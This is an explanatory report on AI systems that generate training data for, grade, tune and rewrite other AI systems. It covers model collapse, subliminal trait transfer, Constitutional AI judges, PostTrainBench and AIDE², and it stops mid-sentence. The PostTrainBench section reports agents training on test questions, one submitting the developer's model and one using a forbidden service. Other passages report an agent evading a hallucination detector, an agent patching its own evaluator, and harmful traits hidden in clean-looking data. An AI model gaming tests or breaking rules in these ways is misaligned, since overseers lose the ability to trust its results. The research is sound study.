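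Models also help to write the environments in which other models practise. An environment is a simulated piece of work, with a task, the tools to attempt it and a check that produces a score. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a post-training process focused on automated pipelines that generate tasks, reference solutions, reward signals and interactive environments. The process used no new algorithms, and DeepSeek credits better data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains". *QUEST* (2026) used fully synthetic tasks to train agents that search for facts and write cited reports. The largest of these agents had the best overall results among recent open agents on eight benchmarks.

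In *Self-Instruct*, a model wrote the training exercises, but people judged the trained model on tasks they had written themselves. When a pipeline produces the exercises, the reference answers and the grading criteria, people set only the general goal. For example, they may decide that the model being trained should get better at repairing software, while the pipeline determines what counts as a repair in each of thousands of exercises.

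### Losing variety

A model that trains on its own output can gradually lose the rarer parts of what it learned. Researchers call this model collapse, and Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known with a 2024 paper in *Nature*. In their set-up, each new model trains on data that earlier models generated. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three errors that build up from one model to the next: each model trains on only a finite sample, it may be unable to represent the true pattern exactly, and training may not find the best approximation it could represent.

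The first error is enough on its own. Suppose some real data follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ². Draw *M* samples and fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. Then draw *M* samples from the fitted curve, fit again, and so on. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average only (1 − 1/*M*) times the variance of the curve they came from. After *n* rounds,

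expected variance = (1 − 1/*M*)<sup>*n*</sup> σ².

With *M* = 100, each round loses 1% of the variance on average, so about 37% remains after 100 rounds. Most chains keep less than that, because a few that keep much more pull up the average, and the median chain keeps only about 13%. The standard correction for this bias, dividing by *M* − 1 instead of *M*, holds the average at 100%, but the median still falls to about 36% because chance errors multiply from round to round. This agrees with *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which treats the process as a random walk of the model's parameters, which biased estimation speeds up.

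In a language model, the edges of the curve correspond to uncommon words, minority opinions and unusual ways of solving a problem. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines total collapse, the end point, as when a model puts all its probability on a single token. Real training sets have far more than 100 samples, so the decline is much slower. But a fact that appears in ten documents still has a small sample, however large the corpus is.

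Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the result depends on throwing the old data away. If each generation trains on the original data together with all the synthetic data so far, they found, collapse no longer occurs. The bell curve shows why. Let the pool of samples grow by *M* each round, and fit the curve to the whole pool. Each new batch is a smaller part of the pool than the last, and round *i* now costs an expected 1/(*i*²*M*) of the variance instead of 1/*M*. What remains after *n* rounds is, on average,

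(1 − 1/*M*)(1 − 1/4*M*)(1 − 1/9*M*) … (1 − 1/*n*²*M*).

With *M* = 100, this stays above 98% however long the process runs.

Later researchers have disputed how reassuring this is. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that the synthetic data eventually far outnumber the real data, and that the final model can be worse than one trained on real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one group that found collapse even in mixed data and another that thinks accumulation only delays it. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues warned. The growing pool avoids collapse if the word means getting worse without limit, but a permanent loss of nearly 2% is a mild case if it means ending up worse than a model trained on real data.

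The bell curve example also leaves out filters. A pipeline that runs code or checks proofs adds information from outside the model in every round, as do fresh seeds. Companies are more likely to see a problem like Phi-4's, where a model trained without web text knew fewer facts. An ordinary benchmark revealed the problem, and the team fixed it by changing the training mixture. People can check for lost variety because they know what might be lost.

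### A preference carried by numbers

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a way for traits to pass between models that is much harder to look for. They called it subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the main experiment. The researchers told a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to prefer a particular animal or tree, and had it generate only numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers and asked about its preferences. The student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

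The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. In another version, the teacher had harmful tendencies, and its student produced harmful outputs too, although the researchers had removed every number with a negative association.

All this happened mainly when the teacher and student were the same underlying model. The theory behind that condition, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) outline in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, is easiest to see in a simplified case. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and acquiring the trait shifts the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then changes by about *J*Δ, where *J* is a matrix that records how the output responds to a small change in each parameter. Training the student to reduce its squared error against the teacher's output moves its parameters in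 the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between that direction and the teacher's own shift is

Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²,

which can never be negative. A small step towards the teacher's output on any subject, lists of numbers included, therefore moves the student either towards the teacher's trait or sideways, and never away from it. A student with different starting parameters has a different *J*, so the guarantee disappears. The argument doesn't say how far the student moves, and for that we need experiments.

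Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that telling a model to love an animal has much the same effect as adding one fixed vector to its internal activity. When they removed that vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of that preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a study that found the signal mostly in a few positions in the data where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Hiding those positions from the student removed most of the transfer.

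Researchers still dispute whether this matters outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to LoRA, a popular shortcut that freezes a model's parameters and trains a small add-on instead. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student's answers mentioned wolves 50% of the time when the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) matched the one used in training. Without a system prompt, they mentioned wolves 13% of the time, compared with 9% for an untrained model.

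Tang and colleagues later found the effect without LoRA, so that shortcut can't be its only cause. They also found that the effect can occur without a shared starting point, though having one helps a great deal. With the same model as teacher and student, 97% of runs produced a student that favoured the animal more than any control student did, and the median gain in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in their starting parameters and in the order of their training data, only 19% of runs did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Their models were much smaller than those Nief and colleagues used, and both groups' models were far smaller than the ones companies sell. The safest reading is that the effect is real but fragile, and usually weak between unrelated models. Widely varied prompts may be an exception, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using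 Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models under those conditions.

Companies often meet the shared-model condition without trying. R1 was trained on samples from an earlier version of itself, while the smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on the same samples started from different base models. If the samples carried an unintended trait, R1 was much more likely than the Qwen and Llama models to pick it up.

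Favourite animals are harmless, and Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that the traits they tested were simple. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a skill would transfer. They trained a teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. They removed anything that mentioned counting letters or spelling and trained a student on the rest. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60% in the best set-up, against 95% for the teacher. They also transferred harmful behaviour from teacher to student through unrelated data.

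### Clean data and hidden faults

People still choose the seeds, write the prompts and set the mixture, and they can explain how a pipeline works, but checking the result is harder. The source code in Thompson's lecture looked clean because the fault was in the binary, whereas in subliminal learning the data look clean even though they carry the fault. A person who read every list of numbers would find no mention of owls.

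Statistical analysis of the data can reveal a little more than reading it. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher had used each number. In one family of models, the replacements still passed on between 40% and 92% of the preference. An engineer who compared those frequencies with an unmodified model's might notice that something was off, but couldn't tell from them that it concerned owls. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* begins to address that problem by searching for text that describes what the data teach. Without such a description, a company has to test the finished student for every trait it can think of.

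If a company notices an odd preference in a new model, searching the training data for it would turn up nothing. The company could then examine the teacher model, if it kept a record of which model wrote which data. But if it looks for a teacher with the same preference, it may miss the right one, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

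A controlled comparison is more reliable. Dubiński and colleagues trained a second student on the same prompts, but with answers from a model that had never practised counting letters. The second student's accuracy stayed at 27%, so the first student's gain must have come from its teacher. Like Wheeler's test for compilers, this method swaps in a source the investigator trusts. It compares how the two students behave, so they needn't match bit for bit. But it requires a trustworthy teacher and a second training run, which could take months for a large model.

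A successful trace would lead back to the teacher model, but perhaps no further. A researcher planted the trait in these experiments, but in a company, possibly nobody chose it. The teacher could have acquired it from data written by an earlier model, or the teacher could belong to someone else, as Phi-4's did. Someone decided to use that teacher, but may have had no way of knowing what else it would teach.

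*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a student model can pick up a trait from the scores another model gives its outputs, even when it trains only on those outputs. Having the student write its own training text would therefore not prevent this transfer.

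## Models that grade and tune other models

Developers also train models on scores, which often come from another model. The training program uses these scores to choose which of the student model's own attempts to reinforce, rather than giving it a teacher model's text to imitate. The scoring standard therefore largely determines what the student learns.

### How a verdict becomes a habit

Before 2022, developers usually taught a chatbot how to behave by paying people to compare pairs of its answers. They trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, then trained the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scored highly. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had a model make some of these comparisons. They kept 135,296 human comparisons of how helpful answers were, but used 182,831 comparisons by a model to train the chatbot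 to be harmless. For the harmlessness training, people supplied only a short list of written principles, which the team called a constitution, and a few worked examples.

The chatbot first learned from corrected replies. In one example, someone asks an assistant trained only to be helpful how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and it recommends an app. Given one prewritten prompt, the assistant identifies what is harmful about its reply, and given another, it rewrites the reply to warn that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. The team collected many such revisions and trained a model on them. The assistant's criticisms of its own replies were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revised replies were still generally less harmful.

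In the next stage, the newly trained chatbot wrote two answers to each prompt, and the model judge read both along with one of 16 principles, picked at random. Under one principle, the judge had to choose the less harmful answer, the one that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The answers were labeled A and B, and the team recorded the probability the judge assigned to each letter.

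The next step is to fit the reward model, which gives every answer a number, *r*. For a plain verdict, the usual loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is

−log s(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)),

where s(*d*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>) is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose the judge prefers answer A, but the reward model currently gives A 0.2 and B 1.2. The difference is −1, s(−1) is about 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. Once the two scores have changed places, the difference is +1 and the loss is only 0.31. It never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

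When the judge is less sure, its verdict should have less effect on the model being trained. If the judge gives A a probability of 60%, the loss becomes −0.6 log s(*d*) − 0.4 log s(−*d*), which is smallest when s(*d*) = 0.6. That happens when the gap *d* is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and widening the gap further would raise the loss. If the probability is 90%, the loss is smallest at a gap of about 2.20.

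Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to maximise

average reward − β × drift,

where drift measures how far the chatbot's answers have moved from those of its starting version, and β sets the price of moving. Without the penalty, the chatbot could end up writing odd text that happens to score well. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of A against B by e<sup>*d*/β</sup>. Suppose the chatbot starts by giving answer A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, and β is 0.5. The 60% verdict raises A's share to 36%, and the 90% verdict raises it to 95%.

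This arithmetic helps explain why Bai and colleagues limited every probability to between 40% and 60%. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities came close to 0% or 100%, and chatbots trained on those verdicts gave extreme answers. With the limit, the gap implied by any single comparison was at most 0.41. People decided how much weight to give the verdicts, although nobody reviewed all of them.

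Too much training still produced chatbots that were harsh with users or kept reassuring them that "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The team reworded some principles to discourage overreaction, and this seemed to help. An advantage of written principles is that people can read 16 of them and change one, whereas nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting chatbots less harmful than chatbots trained on human judgments of harm. The team had told these workers to prefer refusals that gave reasons to evasive ones, which favoured the new method. In the earlier project, workers had simply picked the less harmful answer, which probably taught the chatbot to be evasive.

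### When the judge is wrong

Training can turn a slight bias in a judge into a strong habit. Suppose a judge gives the longer of two equally good answers a probability of 60%, and a chatbot starts out writing long and short answers equally often. If β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 0.5, the share of long answers rises to 69%, and if β is 0.1, it rises to 98%. A group of human labellers could share the same bias, but they would probably disagree with one another more than a single model disagrees with itself. Bai and colleagues varied the judge's principle from one comparison to the next and found that this made the reward model more robust, but varying the principle can't remove a bias that the judge has under every principle.

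A model judging two answers may choose one because of where it appears rather than its content. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists a test of this position bias, which measures how often a judge's choice flips with the order of the answers. In April 2026, the best of 27 models had a flip rate of 19.8%. A developer can ask about each pair in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of queries. When the choice flips, the average is close to 50%, so the reward model learns to score the two answers about equally.

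Judges also tend to favour their own outputs. This matters more when a judge compares different models, because a model trained on the judge's own text could score higher for resembling the judge, even if its answers were no better. The bias is less of a problem when both answers come from the same chatbot, as they did in *Constitutional AI*, although the judge may still prefer whichever answer sounds more like itself.

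Testing how well a model judges requires knowing the right answers. Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 comparisons, many of which they wrote to be difficult. Larger models did better, and the best came close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. But the judging model then labeled more than 400 times as many comparisons as the test contained.

More recent projects screen for unreliable judges. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) drops any task on which a judge's repeated verdicts vary substantially. This catches inconsistent judges but misses those that make the same mistake every time.

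Another approach is to give the judge a rubric, a list of specific things a good answer should or shouldn't contain. HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of medical conversations, works this way. A rubric leaves less to the judge's discretion, but anyone who can read it can aim for the points it lists.

### Agents that do the tuning

Bai and colleagues ran the training themselves. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could do this instead. The researchers gave each agent a small base model, one without any post-training, and a benchmark on which to improve it. The agent had internet access and ten hours on one H100, a widely used AI chip, but no starter code or training data. Four base models and seven benchmarks made 28 tasks. The rules barred agents from training on the test questions, altering the scoring program or submitting a different model.

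In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short Python programs. It searched the web for training data, wrote a filter to keep out the test problems, and began training on about 203,000 examples. When training timed out, it cut the data to 20,000 examples and tried again. It then tracked down a missing configuration file and trained a final version on 30,000 examples. The whole run took 9 hours and 20 minutes, cost $4.62 in model fees, and raised Gemma's score from 0 to 37.3%.

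The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across all tasks. The original base models averaged 7.5%, and the versions their developers had tuned averaged 51.1%. But the base models reached 18.1% without tuning when the prompt included a few worked examples. Much of the agents' improvement therefore probably came from teaching the models the expected format, and Rank and colleagues expected scores of around 30% to be relatively easy to reach for that reason.

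Agents have since passed that level. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports scores for newer agents and for its own system, a team of agents that runs on the model GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark (scores in %) | Base models | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | *TrainExplorer* | Developers' versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 1.7 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| School maths | 20.4 | 41.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
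| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 24.7 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 75.9 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.8 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

The average gives more weight to benchmarks where the developers' own tuning gained less, so a point in competition maths counts about three times as much as a point in function calling. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions, and *TrainExplorer* closed 72%. None of these runs used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or its successor, so the best current agents may do better.

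The developers had teams of experts and far more computing power, often thousands of chip-hours. But each developer had to produce one general-purpose model, whereas the agents tuned a separate copy for each benchmark. This helps explain how agents outscored the developers at calling functions, a narrow skill with a clear score. The scores are good evidence that agents can tune a model for a narrow task, but weaker evidence that they could produce a general assistant.

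How the agents organise their work also matters. In Claude Code, GLM-5.2 scored 31.7%, more than seven points below its score in *TrainExplorer*. Agents working alone tend to pick a familiar method and keep adjusting it. *TrainExplorer* has them choose methods from a library of more than 300 research papers, then change one component at a time. When the score changes, the agents or a person reading their records can see which change was probably responsible.

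Gao and colleagues trained models to be better at tuning other models. Their software turned research papers and existing tests into 281 practice tasks. Stronger models attempted the tasks, and filters removed sessions with cheating, poor technique or no measurable improvement. The researchers then trained an open model from Alibaba on records of the remaining 324 sessions, and its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%.

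### Cheating, and the judge that looks for it

Rank and colleagues used a model judge to enforce the rules. It read each run's code and data, and any run it flagged received the base model's score. In five of the agents they added later in the project, it flagged a total of 23 cases of test material in the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs. In one case, the agent had renamed functions from the test problems but left the logic unchanged. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's own tuned model and wrote in its script that it had done so.

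Other cases are harder to classify. Kimi K2.5 also read the HealthBench files, extracted the rubric criteria and wrote training data to match them. A person might call that cheating or just studying for the exam. The function-calling test keeps its questions in a file labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it, apparently by mistake. The same agent acknowledged that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's service, then did so after hours of failure. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the text still available to the model.

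Because Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents find more ways to cheat. But the runner-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had no flags, and the sample of agents is too small to settle the question. The counts also depend on the judge, which can flag an agent wrongly or miss a violation, so an agent that hid its cheating well would look the same as an honest one.

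### Improving one part of the process

Agents can also speed up AI development without tuning a model. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, has Gemini models propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), an explainer on the Chinese site Huxiu, reports that AlphaEvolve made one matrix multiplication routine in Gemini's training 23% faster. This improvement, which a Gemini model helped find, cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%.

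AlphaEvolve changed infrastructure, not the model's parameters. By Amdahl's law, the routine it sped up must have taken only about a twentieth of the training time. There is also no evidence that the gain compounded. It would compound only if the faster training led to a model that found further savings, and halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%.

People choose the measure of success in AlphaEvolve. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer supplies the instructions, the starting code and the evaluator that scores each version. The evaluator is fairly simple for a routine that must give the right result quickly, but it can be much harder to write for mathematical research. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve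 to valid solutions.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, has AI agents edit their own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. The 2025 system uses a test instead of a proof. It picks an agent from an archive and has it read its own code and the logs of its failures, then rewrite itself. The system then tests the new version on a set of coding problems. The archive also keeps some weak agents, because their descendants sometimes turn out to be the best.

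卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that an agent that rewrites its own code raised its score on SWE-bench, a test of bug fixing, from 20% to 50%. When the researchers did not let the agent that wrote the changes improve, the score reached only 39%. So 11 of the 30 points appear to depend on that agent getting better at making changes, which is some evidence of compounding. But the researchers chose a test that favours compounding, because rewriting an agent and fixing bugs are both coding tasks. When they instead set the goal of reducing made-up statements, the system sometimes evaded the detector for such statements rather than becoming more accurate.

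### "Instrumental in creating itself"

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex*, published on 5 February 2026, made a similar claim about a commercial product, describing the model as "instrumental in creating itself". This meant that early versions helped people build later ones, much as one version of a compiler compiles the next. Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run, follow patterns in it and propose fixes. Engineers used it to improve the software around the model and find the causes of faults users reported. After the launch, it adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic rose and fell.

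This work changed the infrastructure and the agent's code, and fixes to the training run would have changed the parameters too. OpenAI says people directed it. The company reports a powerful acceleration but gives no figure and no comparison with a version that people built without such help. So the announcement is good evidence that the model took part in its own development, but it doesn't show whether the gains compounded.

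The announcement also describes a researcher who wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex did per turn than its predecessor. The model devised some simple text classifiers to estimate users' reactions and its progress on tasks, ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report concluding that people were happier with the new model. Although a person asked the question, GPT-5.3-Codex designed and carried out the evaluation of its own performance.

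### Eight days of rewriting

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, provides the most detailed evidence on compounding. Weco first reported it on 14 July 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), and published a full paper in September. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on AI tasks, such as training a model to reach a target. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code. The parameters of the agents' underlying models don't change.

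Weco's researchers fixed the measure of success. The inner agent can see a public score for each task, but a hidden score decides whether to keep a rewrite. For agent *a*, the grade is the average hidden score over *T* tasks,

*g*(*a*) = (1/*T*) × (hidden score on task 1 + … + hidden score on task *T*),

and the system keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best grade so far. Every agent has the same budget for a given task, so none can win by spending more.

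In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. But that agent also ran the outer loop, so the automated work depended on what the engineers had already built.

Luck alone could account for some of the seven improvements. If all the agents were equally good and their grades varied only by chance, the *k*th grade would set a new record with probability 1/*k*. A series of 100 grades would then have about 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or 4.2, new records after the first grade. The timing of the improvements is better evidence of real progress than their number, because chance records come mostly at the start. Only about 1.3 would be expected from step 28 onwards, and this run had five.

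Srikanth and colleagues also tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything in the run. Some of the improvements were therefore real. Most of them were changes to how the agent searched for solutions and how much of its history it put into each prompt.

The run didn't show whether the gains compounded, because the agent in the outer loop never changed. To test this, the researchers ran the outer loop three times with an improved agent and three times with the human-built one. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The improved agent got close to its final grade in about half as many steps, but the researchers called the result inconclusive because there were only three runs each. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 describes a scale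 on which Weco places AIDE² at Level 1, where self-improvement is more cost-effective than human development. Weco doesn't claim Level 2, which requires the improved agent to be a better improver.

The run also made the agents' results more reliable on a separate task, though nobody had selected for this. The researchers had the agents write faster code for chips, then checked whether the gains in an isolated speed test held up when the code was used to train a real model. The original agent's gains failed that check in 55% of 38 cases, and the final agent's failed in 32%.

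### The limits of a fixed measure

In most of these systems, people keep the measure fixed while the agent changes. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that an agent's progress slows or stops once it has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2026) adds that where progress stops depends on how good the system is and how well people measure improvement. If two agents pass every test, the score gives no reason to prefer either, even if one writes much better code.

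An obvious remedy is to let the evaluator improve along with the agent, as in recent work cited by Srikanth and colleagues. But the agent may then score better because the measure has become easier to satisfy. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that an open-ended system would have to strengthen its evaluator without being able to game it, and finds little public evidence that such a system exists. According to the essay, current agents can edit prompts, tools and code but cannot change how success is defined.

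That boundary is less firm in practice. In the AIDE² run, the hidden scoring program for one task crashed on every test case if a single case failed. The final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the patch repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair was sensible, but an agent had changed a program that helped decide whether to keep that agent, and the change may explain part of the rise in the agent's grade.

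### Who decides what meets the standard

People set the goals in all these projects, and Der Spiegel (2026) reports one researcher's view that people still choose which part of the code an AI should improve. But a goal can leave much undecided. AlphaEvolve's evaluator only has to time a routine and check its result, and a person with the same equipment would get much the same answer. A judge model that must decide what a wise and friendly person would say has far more discretion. People wrote that principle, but the model's verdicts determined much of what it meant in practice.

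Engineers understand how training from AI feedback works, and they can read the scripts that a tuning agent writes. Evolved code is harder to understand. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts of their final agent improve its performance and which are leftovers. One rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed it over finished runs, they found that it had never changed a choice.

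People now often check a model's work by checking the model that judges it. They can compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with their own and test the finished model, as Bai and colleagues did. For the other verdicts, they rely on the judge being as good as it was on the sample.

Tracing a fault is easiest when a person can change one thing and see what happens. Bai and colleagues could reword a principle, though they report only an impression that this helped. A single verdict is easy to look up if the developer has kept it, but a chatbot's habit is harder to trace because it comes from many thousands of verdicts. The AIDE² team can't say which rewrites made their agent's speed gains more genuine, and a harmful side effect might have been just as hard to trace.

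## How much of AI development is now done by AI

A company can count the lines of code its models wrote and the tokens of training data they produced, but it can't combine these counts into one total because they are in different units. To get a figure for AI development as a whole, some researchers have instead tried listing the tasks involved and rating how much of each one AI does. Others measure how fast models are improving and estimate how much of that speed is due to AI.

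### Levels of automation

Economists usually study automation by breaking jobs into tasks. Their standard source, O\*NET, describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy, but its tasks for computer researchers are broad, such as analysing problems and developing solutions that involve hardware or software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a finer list of more than sixty tasks, grouped into six categories that OpenAI later used to sort its agents' work. Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. The table uses invented examples to apply that scale to one task on the list, watching a training run and fixing whatever goes wrong.

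| Level | What AI does | Example: watching a training run |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Adds nothing | An engineer watches the graphs and restarts the run after a crash |
| AL1 | Helps now and then, without changing how the work is done | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2 (assists) | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | A model summarises the logs, and the engineer finds the fault and fixes it |
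| AL3 (collaborates) | Does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the decisions | The engineer suspects bad data, has an agent test several batches and decides what to remove |
| AL4 (leads) | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks an agent to keep the run healthy and approves its repair |
| AL5 (autonomous) | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | Agents find and repair the fault, and the engineer may never hear of it |

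"Tool" is the natural word up to AL2. It still fits at AL3, where a person decides what to do with each piece of work but may not follow every detail. At AL4 the engineer is more like a manager, who still sets the goal and approves the result but can do both without understanding the method.

A system can rate high on the scale and still be a tool. A compiler is plainly a tool, yet it would rate AL5 because it translates a program from start to finish without help. People fixed its method in advance and can explain every step, whereas an agent that leads an investigation chooses its method as it goes. The scale therefore helps judge whether "tool" is the right description mainly for tasks where there is a method to choose.

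Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and warns that its list of tasks is based on how people do research now. For example, AI systems might not need to write a memo summarising their findings if they can share them another way. A company could then automate its research without automating that task.

### Anthropic's index

In September 2026 Anthropic used the scale to rate its own work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents three measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that the company will publish these measures regularly.

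IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, explains how Anthropic built the first measure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It grouped them into 542 categories at various levels of detail, with 378 at the most specific level. Claude investigated how each kind of task was done and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

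Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3, one level below where Claude leads.

The jump from 1% to 26% may exaggerate how much the work changed, because the index counts tasks in which Claude's share passes a threshold. Suppose the rater considers Claude to be leading a task when it does more than 75% of the work. If Claude did 70% of every task in February and 80% in August, the index would rise from zero to 100%, although Claude's contribution had grown by only ten percentage points.

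The same problem makes the index hard to extrapolate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a forecast by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's data, that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may come close to full automation by the end of that year. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 51% the following February, while an S-shaped (logistic) curve reaches 92%. Two data points aren't enough to determine which curve is right, or whether the last tasks will prove much harder than the first.

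Anthropic also relied on Claude to judge Claude's share of the work. Staff could check this by rating a sample of the tasks independently, but they too would be working from written records. Agents log almost everything they do, whereas two researchers who drop a project over lunch may leave no record of the decision. The sample could therefore miss some of the work in which people matter most.

### What "four times as productive" means

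AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up by much. In Anthropic's March 2026 survey, though, staff typically estimated a fourfold gain in output. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that outsiders could not tell what this meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* separates several things a company might mean by a fourfold gain:

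- The company would do equally well without AI if everyone worked four times as fast, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Greenblatt calls this serial labour acceleration.
- It would do equally well without AI if it had four times as many similar employees. This is a much smaller gain, since a larger staff has to divide the work and coordinate.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This could be true even if nobody would have bothered with much of that work otherwise.
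- AI did a certain fraction of the work, such as 80% of the lines of code. It is hard to convert a fraction like this into a speed.

Greenblatt's own low-confidence guess was a serial acceleration of about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. He thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. If he came to believe the fourfold figure in the first sense, his median forecast for fully automated coding would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

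METR had similar complaints about an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. It considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and it objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had used this survey to argue that AI's contribution was limited, while the later survey suggested that it was very large. If staff can't estimate their own productivity reliably, neither survey is strong evidence.

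The amount of code merged at Anthropic has risen eightfold. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before, this rise means coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

A simple model shows why so much depends on the quality of the extra code. Suppose research output is proportional to

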